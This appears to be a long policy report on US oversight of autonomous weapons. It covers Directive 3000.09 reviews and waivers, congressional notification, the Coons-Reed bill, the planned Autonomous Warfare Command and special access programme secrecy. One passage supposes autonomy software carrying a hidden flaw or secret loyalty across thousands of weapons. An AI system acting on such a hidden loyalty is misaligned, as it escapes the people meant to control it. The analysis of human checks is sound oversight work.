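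Under the normal process, any reviewer can block a weapon, but a waiver needs only a request from one reviewer and the deputy secretary's approval. Suppose each official has an independent 20% chance of refusing. There is then a 51% chance that all three reviewers approve fielding. There is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the four officials who can request a waiver would do so, and an 80% chance that the deputy secretary would agree, so the weapon gets through about 80% of the time. But the same president appoints all five officials, so their decisions are unlikely to be independent.

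The directive doesn't define "urgent military need" or limit how long a waiver lasts. It also doesn't stop an official from requesting a waiver after a colleague has refused, or require the deputy secretary to hear the colleague's reasons. A waiver can also reduce the number of people who know about a weapon, because the working group's ten offices then have no review to support.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but the directive's separate requirements for testing, legal review and operator training still apply. After a waiver, the army would still have to test the truck-hunting version, but the three senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the tests were good enough.

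There is a reasonable case for a waiver. If an enemy finds a way to ground every remotely piloted drone, soldiers may die while officials wait for paperwork on a weapon that could replace the drones. A waiver that expired after 60 days unless the reviewers approved the weapon would meet most of that need. It would also give an official who had refused to approve the weapon another chance to be heard.

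### Almost no public record

In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to Breaking Defense, either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. Part of the reason is probably that weapons were still experimental. The most advanced American projects, such as the Air Force's unmanned combat aircraft and the Navy's unmanned ships, were still experiments in 2023.

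The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. When campaigners against autonomous weapons asked in January 2023 how it had used the process, it told them it could not comment on specific weapons, according to Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Congressional Research Service wrote in March 2026 that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

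In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News, in a report that NDTV carried, that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". If that were true of every American weapon, reviewers would have had little to approve for fielding. But the statement may not cover weapons that select targets with simpler software, and it doesn't rule out weapons still in development. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often reviewers have refused a weapon, whether a waiver has ever overridden the reviewers, or what happened to anyone who refused.

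The directive requires weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and reviewers are supposed to apply those principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although reviewers must check for a monitoring system before fielding.

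The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and some were not weapons. The results still suggest that a reviewer could receive a file in which nobody had worked out how to do the monitoring. The division that helps teach the principles to the rest of the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

### What Congress learns, and when

Congress has made waivers harder to hide. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a successor (10 U.S.C. 130g). The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and say how long it should last. It must be unclassified, but the secretary may add a classified annex.

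Once notified of a waiver, the committees can compare the stated reason with what they know of the war, call the deputy secretary to a hearing, demand the test results or cut the weapon's funding. An official who expects to defend a waiver before hostile senators may also be slower to grant one, which may be the law's most useful effect.

Congress may not be notified of a waiver until after the weapon's first attack. If the deputy secretary signed Starling's waiver on 1 March, the army could launch the drones on 4 March and Congress might hear nothing until 31 March. The law doesn't require the notice to name the official who requested the waiver or to mention that another official had refused to approve the weapon. A notice about Starling could be complete and accurate without mentioning the buses. The committees don't have to publish the notice.

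The duty also applies only to waivers. If the army had classified Starling as exempt, there would be no waiver, and Congress would receive no notice under this section. The same act expanded the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons, which must now cover legal reviews.

### The order for a new version

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It requires the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum's broader aims are to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial products, make sure the systems are reliable and controllable, and keep commanders accountable for how they use them. It contains rules for suppliers and calls for a classified annex.

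The first of these aims includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Hegseth could reasonably read that as an instruction to shorten the senior review, though the memorandum doesn't mention that review. The memorandum also calls for rigorous testing, so a faster process need not be a weaker one. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, says the memorandum pays lip service to constitutional rights.

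According to the memorandum, the new directive should ensure that the Pentagon adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command". This is a different aim from preserving human judgement. A weapon that always respects the chain of command won't attack on its own initiative or obey a hacker, but it may carry out whatever the person at the top orders. Nuclear locks have the same limitation. The memorandum defines the chain of command as existing to achieve "a lawful objective", which gives officials some basis for designing weapons that reject unlawful orders, but it doesn't specify who decides whether an objective is lawful.

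Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later with six questions, asking for answers by 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new directive would prevent attacks on American troops by their own weapons and protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether adversaries might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that would lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to the United States, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone organisation, had staff working on civilian harm.

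These are good questions about accidents, but none covers who would sign under the new rules or whether the deputy secretary would keep the power to waive the review. Hegseth had no legal duty to answer a letter from one senator.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive in June as a relatively obscure document that had become central to an argument about military AI. In late July, Just Security was still arguing that the Pentagon should update its definitions, not overhaul them. Three months after the deadline, no revised text appears to be public. Hegseth may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without publishing it. The Pentagon did much the same with its targeting doctrine in April, so the lack of a published revision does not prove that the 2023 version is still in force. The public therefore doesn't know whether the same four officials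 still sign.

Members of the defence committees may know more. A 2023 law requires the defence secretary to tell them within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain why. But the laws that the Congressional Research Service lists require notices and reports, not the senior review itself. Hegseth could cut the three signatures to one, or let each armed service approve its own weapons, as long as he told the committees afterwards. He would then have little need for waivers, and Congress would receive fewer notices about individual weapons.

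### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth has openly changed how the Pentagon approves weapons that stop drones. He signed a memo on 28 September and issued a corrected version dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials must now treat delay on a counter-drone request as an operational risk. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If an official does nothing for 30 days, the requester must tell the defence secretary's office.

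*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a Pentagon announcement published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes a memo that gives lawyers about ten days to review a counter-drone weapon once they have the information they need. The memo also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of the same system in the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. According to the announcement, the memo doesn't change the rules for using these weapons in operations.

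The November version mostly changes which lawyers are involved. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported that completed legal reviews now reach the general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The September version had sent them through a deputy general counsel. The new version also drops a line about that deputy helping to coordinate "a fielding review". According to a footnote, the correction removes references to the deputy's post, so the deletion probably doesn't abolish fielding reviews.

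The memo doesn't appear to change who approves weapons in a senior review, and Vincent's article on the November version doesn't mention Directive 3000.09. A counter-drone weapon that needs senior review would presumably still need it. But many counter-drone weapons, such as an automatic gun that protects a base under an operator's supervision, would be exempt. For those, the main checks before fielding are the ordinary safety and legal reviews, and the memo speeds up both.

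Reusing a good test result is sensible, especially when unidentified drones are flying over military bases. The larger change is that approving a weapon becomes easier than refusing it, though lawyers and officials can still refuse. A lawyer with doubts about a weapon now has about ten days to resolve them, and an official who refuses a request must defend the refusal in writing to a task force created to get these weapons into use.

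### The Coons-Reed bill

Two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, want to put a review into law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) copies much of the directive, including the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgement. If the bill passed, a president or defence secretary could not repeal it with a memorandum. The bill would also ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement, and ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

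The bill starts the review earlier than the directive does. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, would have to verify a weapon before the Pentagon began prototyping or formal development, so officials could object while changing the design was still cheap. The same under secretary would verify the weapon again before fielding, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary wouldn't need the vice chairman's consent, so the vice chairman would lose his veto.

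Under the bill, Starling would need two signatures from one person, compared with six from four people under the directive. If that person had a 20% chance of refusing, the weapon would be approved 80% of the time, about the same as in the waiver example. The person verifying the weapon would also run the Pentagon's research and engineering, and so might be less critical of it than others would be. The bill would be a stronger check if it also required a signature from the director of operational testing, whose job is already to find out whether weapons work.

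The bill has no general waiver like the deputy secretary's. But the research under secretary could temporarily waive the updated legal review before fielding, for longer than a year, if the Pentagon was deploying the weapon in a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". One official could therefore both verify a weapon and excuse it from a final legal check.

Each verification would expire after three years, which suits software, because a weapon that was safe in 2027 may have had dozens of updates by 2030 and face an enemy who has learned to deceive it. Weapons that passed the directive's review would have to go through the new one too. But a "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon would count as verified, and the bill doesn't define that phrase. The army might argue that Starling with trucks added is substantially similar to the original.

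The bill also makes the human-judgement standard oddly vague. It divides "appropriate levels of human judgment" into two levels based on how much danger a weapon poses if it fails. Level 1 means little or no risk to life, and level 2 means moderate or high risk. The bill doesn't specify how much human judgement either level requires.

### Could a committee block a weapon?

The bill's strongest check concerns weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The bill would require personnel to monitor every autonomous weapon that uses AI, but the defence secretary could exempt an unmonitored one if, after a review, he found it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the monitored alternatives. He would have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

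This closely resembles an arrangement the Supreme Court struck down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration law let the attorney general suspend a person's deportation, but either house of Congress could cancel the suspension with a resolution. The House of Representatives cancelled the suspension for Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The court ruled that an action by Congress that changes the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature is legislation, so it must pass both houses and go to the president, who can sign or veto it.

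A committee's objection under the Coons-Reed bill would fail this test. Before the objection, the secretary could expect to field an unmonitored weapon, and afterwards the law would forbid it. This would happen without a vote in either house or a chance for the president to veto the decision. A committee almost certainly can't cancel an executive decision in this way if a whole house can't.

Supporters could reply that the bill sets a general rule and allows exceptions only on a condition, which Congress is free to choose. But the attorney general's power in *Chadha* was conditional in much the same way. Supporters could also cite Congress's constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces, but Congress normally has to use that power by passing laws, so this argument probably fails too.

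A court would then have to decide whether the rest of the exemption survives. In *Chadha*, the justices removed the legislative veto and left the attorney general's power in place. Doing the same here could give the secretary more freedom than the senators intended. The 30-day period is in the same clause as the objection, so if the court deleted the whole clause, the secretary could field the weapon as soon as he had notified the committees. The court could instead conclude that Congress would never have allowed unmonitored weapons without the objection, and strike down the whole exemption.

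Read literally, the bill would free an exempt weapon from monitoring, the three-year limit and the duty to include a way of switching it off. The bill's testing requirements would not apply either, because they cover only weapons subject to its general policy. The ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement would still apply. The drafters probably intended to exempt such weapons only from monitoring, and could fix the wording by naming that one requirement.

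A committee's objection might still have some effect despite being unconstitutional. Congress has continued to write requirements for committee approval into laws since 1983, and departments have often complied because the same committees control or influence their budgets. A secretary would have good reason to listen if he needed money for 10,000 more drones next year, but less if he had already bought them, and the president could tell him to treat the objection as advice.

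Congress has lawful alternatives. It could require the secretary to wait 30 days after giving notice, which would leave time to pass a law against the weapon. But the president could veto that law, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. A stricter rule would ban each unmonitored weapon unless Congress passed a law permitting it. The president would then need majorities in both houses before fielding the weapon, and Congress could block it by doing nothing. A useful weapon might wait months for a vote, so the rule would probably need an exception for defence against an attack already under way.

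The bill's last confirmed step was its introduction in the Senate in 2026. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its provisions could also become law as part of the annual defence act.

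## The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command: buying, testing and commanding in one organisation

In the US military, one organisation usually buys a weapon, another tests it and a third commands the forces that use it. Pete Hegseth wants to combine much of this work for drones and other robotic weapons. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, with a four-star commander and "service-like authorities". The Pentagon hopes to establish it by 1 October 2027, but an office that Hegseth created in June already has many of its planned powers.

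### Who buys and who fights

US law divides military work between the services and the combatant commands. The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force recruit people, train them and buy their equipment. The combatant commands are top-level headquarters that direct forces in operations, each covering a region or a function. Orders for operations go from the president to the defence secretary and then to a combatant commander, bypassing the heads of the services.

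Suppose the Air Force buys an attack drone and trains a squadron to fly it. The Air Force can't send the squadron to bomb a target in the Middle East, because Central Command directs operations there. Central Command can use the squadron, but it didn't choose the drone's maker and doesn't decide which pilots to promote.

Congress adopted the modern form of this division in 1986, mainly so that the services would fight together under one commander. The division also makes a weapon harder to misuse, because the people who buy it and the people who use it work for different four-star officers. The defence secretary can give orders to both officers, but he needs people in both organisations to carry them out.

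Special Operations Command is the main exception. Congress created it after a failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages from Iran. Its commander trains special forces, prepares their budget and buys equipment that only they need, such as modified helicopters. The services still recruit the troops and supply ordinary equipment, and regional commanders normally control missions in their regions. A civilian assistant secretary oversees the command's training and buying, much as the army secretary oversees the Army.

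Hegseth's "service-like authorities" appear to mean budget and buying powers of this kind, according to an article in the National Law Review. The precedent is imperfect because special forces are a small part of the military with unusual needs, whereas drones may end up in almost every unit. A command with the same powers over drones could therefore shape what every service buys.

### From an office to a command

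The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed such a command before Hegseth did. In June it voted 18–9 for its version of the 2027 defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Section 917 would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. It would be the first new combatant command since President Trump re-established Space Command in 2019, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*.

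On 29 June, Hegseth put one director in charge of most of the Pentagon's unmanned programmes. His memo, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), covers smaller drones, robot boats and ground vehicles, counter-drone weapons, and the software for autonomy and swarms, but not the largest existing programmes. The director reports to the deputy secretary and decides whether a programme moves to its next stage. The office also directs the services' spending on these weapons, sets safety standards, oversees operational testing and decides when a weapon is ready for mass production. It can halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. The memo doesn't give the director command of forces in operations.

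Three months later, Hegseth told the same office to prepare the new command, an effort he named Project Agincourt. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he made Owen West the office's chief executive and Max Strasiser its chief operating officer. West, a former energy trader, had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with commercial technology companies. Strasiser is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL who has led the development of unmanned systems. Both now report directly to Hegseth.

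The services have begun to reorganise too. On 1 October the acting army secretary ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and put one official in charge of buying autonomous equipment, according to the National Law Review. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth has said each service will set up a component command.

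*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that West and Strasiser set the team's next deadlines in a one-page memo on 30 November. The team had until 4 December to send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create careers in robotics. It must consult Congress about the command's proposed powers by 31 December and send the president a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027. The services were therefore due to receive instructions almost four weeks before the deadline for consulting Congress. According to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

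### What the president can do without Congress

Published accounts differ on whether the command needs a new law. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute, while the National Law Review says the president can create such a command himself.

The statute, 10 U.S.C. 161, supports the *National Law Review*'s account. It requires the president to establish combatant commands through the defence secretary, with advice from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He doesn't need Congress's permission, but he must notify it within 60 days of creating a command, except during hostilities or when they are imminent. Section 917 relies on this power, providing that the president "may establish under section 161" the robotics command. But a command created in this way wouldn't automatically have the powers of Special Operations Command, which come from a separate law.

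| Step | Who can take it |
|---|---|
| Create the command | The president, who must notify Congress |
| Appoint a four-star commander | The president, if the Senate confirms the nominee |
| Lend the command the secretary's buying and budget powers | The secretary, within existing law |
| Give the command powers that a later secretary can't withdraw | Congress |
| Provide new money | Congress |
| Stop a later president from abolishing the command | Congress |

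The secretary could give the command considerable authority by delegating his own powers. In June, Hegseth used an existing law to let the unmanned-systems office, instead of the usual acquisition officials, approve programmes at each stage. He could presumably make similar arrangements for AutoWarCom. But he can't delegate powers he lacks, such as spending money that Congress hasn't provided.

A command built by delegation could also face fewer restrictions than one under section 917. The Senate text would limit the size of some contracts, restrict when the commander may take control of forces in another commander's region, and require annual reports to Congress. None of those limits would apply if the president used section 161 alone and section 917 never became law. But a commander with delegated powers would depend heavily on the secretary, who could withdraw them after a disagreement.

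Section 917's prospects are uncertain. The House bill has no matching provision and instead orders updates to the policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. On 14 July, 50 senators voted to move towards debating the Senate bill and 46 voted against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026), but supporters needed 60 votes. On 23 July, senators withdrew the motion to begin debate, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

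Negotiators can agree on a final defence bill even if the full Senate never passes its own version, as they have in several recent years. In early December 2026, though, no final text containing section 917 appeared to be public. The committee's approval doesn't show that Congress as a whole supports the command.

### Could the command certify its own weapons?

Section 917 of *Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for such a command, although AutoWarCom may turn out differently. It would make the commander the principal authority for operational testing of all robotic and autonomous programmes. The commander would decide whether a weapon was effective and suitable for combat, and could also set up test ranges, write the test plans and issue what the bill calls "independent reports".

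The bill would have one headquarters under the commander both write the requirements for new weapons and use the command's special testing powers. The same staff could therefore set the requirements for a drone and decide whether it had met them.

Under the bill, the Pentagon's independent testing office would keep its oversight of the programmes on its list. These are mainly large programmes, though the office's director can add others. Many cheap drones would probably not be on the list.

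Suppose the command wants 4,000 small attack drones at $4,500 each, a total of $18 million. Section 917 would allow the secretary to let the commander buy limited quantities for tests, prototypes and initial fielding, up to $20 million per contract, so this order fits under the cap. The commander's staff write the requirement, sign the contract, run the trials and report that the drones work. The component commands then train the operators. Unless the independent office has added the drones to its list, nobody outside the command has to agree with the test results.

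So the command could certify some of its own weapons. Other checks would remain, such as legal review and, for some autonomous weapons, review by senior officials. But those officials would rely on a test report from the organisation that wanted the weapon.

The $20 million cap also has a large exception for products that a service has already put in a catalogue with agreed prices and terms. The commander could buy as many drones from these catalogues as the budget allowed. Under the June memo, the unmanned-systems office controls the Pentagon's drone catalogues, including the requirements for listing a product.

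There is a reasonable argument for letting a combat command run tests: its troops will depend on the drones, so its commander has a strong reason to find out whether they fail. But a commander who has promised 4,000 drones by the summer may also be reluctant to report in May that they don't work. The services already do some of their own testing, but their operational testers work separately from the offices that buy the weapons. Section 917 doesn't require the command to keep a similar separation.

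The independent office's role could shrink further. The bill would require the defence secretary to evaluate every year how well the command tests, and to report any recommendations for changing the exception for major programmes on the independent office's list. A secretary pleased with the command could use the report to ask Congress to narrow that exception.

### Speed, standards and waste

The main argument for the command is speed. In his June memo, Hegseth wrote that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year and that the United States has been slow to field them in large numbers. In September he said that Ukraine's experience showed the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). If an enemy learns to jam a drone in three weeks, a two-year purchasing process is too slow. In a command that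 buys, tests and uses drones, an operator could report a failed radio and an engineer could start work on it the same day.

Hegseth also wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. That could spread control if units freely choose their own equipment, but it would do so much less if one office ran the catalogue they had to choose from and approved the software.

Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, argues that the command would standardise how the armed forces use unmanned systems in combat. An army drone and a navy boat could then share a target's position without engineers building a special link. The command would also reduce the scattered responsibility that Sania and colleagues described, because one commander would be easier to hold responsible than a dozen programme offices.

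Some critics think the command would slow everything down. The Air & Space Forces Association, which supports the Air Force, argues in its *Letter on Robotic and Autonomous Command NDAA Provision* (2026) that engineers should develop unmanned aircraft alongside the crewed aircraft they will fly with. The letter quotes David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who thinks militaries should organise around objectives, not types of hardware. He believes a separate command would complicate decisions about targets and communications, and that an enemy could exploit the confusion. These objections are serious, but the association also has an interest in keeping drones under Air Force control.

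Others object to the cost. In a Responsible Statecraft article republished by Common Dreams, Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities says the command would duplicate work done elsewhere. The article notes that in December 2025 the Pentagon was considering cutting its combatant commands from 11 to eight. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute expects a robotics command to act as a "sales team" for robots, because commands tend to lobby for their own missions. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center worries that entrenched interests would make the command hard to close.

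Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the command's start-up funds depend on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority, and that its passage is in doubt. In the speech that announced AutoWarCom, Hegseth urged Congress to pass a $350 billion reconciliation package, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. Congress could therefore delay the command by withholding money, though it can't stop the president from formally creating one.

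### Concentrated power

Most of the published criticism is about waste or poor performance. Deptula warns about centralised control, but mainly because it could make the weapons less responsive to the commanders who need them. The June memo and section 917 also give good reasons to worry about how much control a few people could gain.

Much of that control would be over information. The unmanned-systems office helps decide which facts about its weapons are secret, in consultation with the Pentagon's intelligence chief, and the office that handles special access programmes supports it directly. The director also leads discussions with Congress about these weapons, and the heads of other Pentagon organisations must coordinate with the office before they discuss design or testing with lawmakers. If the navy secretary wanted to tell senators that a robot boat had failed its trials, he would first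 have to contact the office responsible for the boat. The memo doesn't require him to get its permission, but the office would have time to pressure him to stay quiet.

The memo also puts some of the officials who approve autonomous weapons on a new executive board, which gives direction and recommendations to the office that develops them. The deputy secretary chairs the board, and its members include the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for acquisition and research. These four officials also sign or waive senior reviews. Sitting on the board may help them notice problems early, but they may also have spent two years supporting a weapon before they have to decide whether to refuse it. The remaining reviewer, the under secretary for policy, isn't on the board unless the deputy secretary adds him.

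Someone on the office's staff would have less protection. The director may take control of people from other Pentagon organisations and contribute to their performance evaluations. If those people included testers, the director would have a say in the careers of people who criticised the office's weapons. The office's lawyers have more independence because the Pentagon's general counsel approves their selection and supervises them.

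Section 917 is most restrictive about command of forces. The robotics commander couldn't control forces in another commander's region unless that commander agreed or the defence secretary specifically ordered it. The secretary could therefore override a regional commander's refusal. A regional commander who objected could appeal to the secretary or the president, but either might be the one who wanted the transfer.

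This matters most inside the United States. Section 917 would put a robotics headquarters under each regional command, including Northern Command, which covers the United States and whose missions include supporting civil authorities. The secretary could order the robotics commander to take control of drones there, bypassing the head of Northern Command. Other laws restricting the use of troops for policing would still apply, but a president willing to break them would need to persuade one robotics commander, whose organisation would already have bought and tested the drones and trained their operators.

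A commander who refused could be dismissed. Field (2026) writes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that some lawmakers regard recent dismissals of top military leaders as politically motivated. The Senate bill includes a section on notifying Congress when certain generals and admirals leave early or lose their posts. Notification might let senators question a dismissed officer, but it wouldn't keep the officer in command.

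Common software could matter even more than command of the forces. If one office sets the standards for autonomy software across the services, a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty could affect thousands of weapons at once. Two companies can build different software that sends messages in the same format, so the Pentagon could get most of the benefit Wicker describes by standardising the messages and requiring different suppliers for the software that selects targets.

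None of this shows that Hegseth wants the command for an unlawful purpose, and its power would have limits. The services would still recruit the troops, regional commanders would still control most operations, and crewed forces would far outnumber the command's staff. The National Law Review expects the unmanned-systems office to remain small, with most buying left to the services. The president and the defence secretary already have authority over every organisation involved, but AutoWarCom would reduce the number of organisations whose cooperation they need.

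Congress could keep much of the speed and reduce this risk. The command could buy and try drones quickly, while testers outside it decided whether the drones were ready to be fielded on a large scale. Congress could also require the secretary to tell the defence committees within a day whenever he gave the robotics commander control of forces over a regional commander's objection. In an emergency, that would take one short message, and the committees might still have time to question the order.

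## Secret programmes and unpublished targeting rules

The planned robotics command would bring more decisions under one commander. Secrecy can concentrate control further by limiting which officers, lawyers, testers and legislators hear of a decision in time to oppose it, as happened with the drone flights over Pyongyang.

### Getting into a special access programme

The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) allows a special access programme, open only to named people, when a law requires one or when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary classification would not protect it well enough. An advanced autonomous weapon could easily qualify for such a programme.

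Access to a secret programme requires more than a Top Secret clearance. Someone already inside the programme has to nominate each newcomer and explain why that person needs to know about it. An official then approves the request, and even in the more tightly held programmes that official can be the programme's own manager. The policy limits access to "the minimum number of personnel necessary". A tester who has heard rumours about a faulty drone therefore needs an insider to nominate her before she can see its file, and an insider who expects a bad report has little reason to do so. The policy does count oversight as a valid reason for access, and the Pentagon's director of operational testing can pick secret weapons programmes to oversee.

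The Department of Defense's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) sets out how much outsiders may learn about each kind of programme.

| Kind of programme | What outsiders may know | Who in Congress may have access |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | That it exists, but not its secret details | Members of the defence committees, and a few of their staff |
| Unacknowledged | Nothing, because its existence is secret | The same people |
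| Waived (an unacknowledged programme with tighter limits) | Nothing | The chair and senior minority member of each committee, and a few of their staff |

Timber Wind, a project to develop a nuclear-powered rocket, was once unacknowledged, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The deputy secretary of defence, who can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons, also approves any special access programme that protects something new. He chairs the 20-member committee that oversees all these programmes. Its members include the general counsel and all four officials who sign senior reviews, so making a weapon secret shouldn't hide it from the people who must approve it. But secrecy can still weaken their review, because an under secretary who can't show the test data to her best engineer will probably find fewer faults.

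The procedure protects dissent better than a waiver of senior review does, because officials who recommend a new programme to the deputy secretary must include the views of anyone who disagreed.

A new weapon doesn't always need a new secret programme. The director of the Pentagon's special access office, who reports to the deputy secretary, can add the weapon to an existing programme if a working group of officials agrees. Suppose a secret programme already covers a drone that attacks radars, and engineers adapt the drone to attack vehicles. If the working group considers the new version similar enough to the old one, the deputy secretary may not have to approve its secrecy arrangements. The new version could still need senior review as a weapon.

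### Twelve legislators at most

Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about a special access programme at least 30 days before starting it. Congress also required yearly reports on each programme's purpose and cost, but a note in the Code gives 31 December 2021 as the end date for those reports. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction still refers to reporting requirements, so some of this reporting may continue in another form.

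The defence secretary can withhold information from these reports if including it would harm national security. He must then give the information, and his reasons for withholding it, to the chair and the senior minority member of each defence committee. By law, there are six defence committees: the armed services committee, the appropriations committee and the appropriations subcommittee on defence in each chamber. That makes 12 people, or fewer if someone holds two of the posts. FAS gives the more commonly cited figure of eight, presumably because it leaves out the subcommittees. The leaders of the two intelligence committees may also learn of a waived programme that concerns intelligence, which would add four people.

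Of the 535 voting members of Congress, 12 would know about a waived programme run only by the military. Half of those 12 would come from the minority party in their chamber, so a president can't lawfully confine knowledge of the programme to his own party. This is probably the strongest feature of the arrangement.

The 12 can question officials in private but would struggle to do much more. They need votes to cut the programme's funding, and the colleagues casting those votes can't know what the money is for. The Pentagon's instruction also bars them from consulting their personal staff. The committees' staff directors and one security manager per committee may have access, but bringing in anyone else requires approval from the secretary or deputy secretary. A senator who doubted that a drone could tell soldiers from farmers would need the Pentagon's permission to ask a specialist colleague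 about it.

The secretary's legal power to withhold information covers the reports but not the 30-day notice, which must go to the committees. Read literally, the law means the full committees should be told when even a waived programme is about to start. The Pentagon's access rules suggest that only the senior members are told. Congress could settle this by adding a sentence to the law, and could also let each chair choose two more colleagues to receive the details.

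Legislators also have trouble getting information from companies. A contractor may not give them material from a special access programme without approval from the director of the Pentagon's special access office. According to *White House sets limits on contractors' contacts with Congress* (Wakeman, 2026), a broader order from November 2026 now requires companies to report requests from Congress and withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, or risk losing their contracts. An engineer who took test results from a secret programme straight to a senator would break the access rules even if the results were alarming, and could lose her job.

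### The double black box

Even people with full access may not understand how a weapon chooses its targets, because the reasoning of its AI is hard to inspect. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who advised the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022, calls the combination of this problem and secrecy a "double black box", according to the Miller Center's *The Double Black Box*. Secrecy is the outer box, and the AI is the inner one.

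Suppose a secret drone attacks an ambulance. If engineers programmed it with simple rules, an investigator who gets access may be able to find the rule that caused the mistake. If the drone uses a neural network, its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that software adjusted during training, and no single line of code explains the attack. The investigator can show the network thousands of pictures of ambulances and measure how often it makes the same mistake, but she may never learn why, even if the people who run the programme answer all her questions honestly.

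In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), a review of Deeks's book, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center describes how this hampers particular officials. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data that a contractor used to train a system. Legislators may not know how much autonomy a weapon had, or whether AI contributed to civilian deaths, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Deeks also doubts that Congress will want to investigate much, because both parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

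She mainly proposes a law that would limit high-risk uses of AI in national security and require the government to report them. She draws on the rules for covert action, which already require presidents to report secret operations abroad to Congress, and on the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president to notify Congress soon after sending forces into hostilities. She would also ban AI from nuclear command and control, create a joint congressional committee on AI, and set up an independent board of experts with access to secrets.

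Patel supports more reporting but points out that both models assume separate events, such as a raid or a deployment, whereas military AI may run all day. A drone force that makes 50 targeting decisions a minute makes 72,000 a day, and no committee could review them individually. Congress would have to choose what triggers a notice. Changes to the system's limits, such as a longer target list or a larger search area, would be a sensible trigger because people make them and they are far less frequent. An attack on anything outside the approved list could also trigger a notice.

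Patel also asks whether legislators and their staff have the expertise to judge what they receive. A joint committee could hire specialists, but they would be little help if the existing rules kept them out of waived programmes. But Congress can supervise a network without understanding how it works. It could require the Pentagon to report how often a weapon misidentified ambulances in independent tests, and refuse to fund the weapon if the rate was too high.

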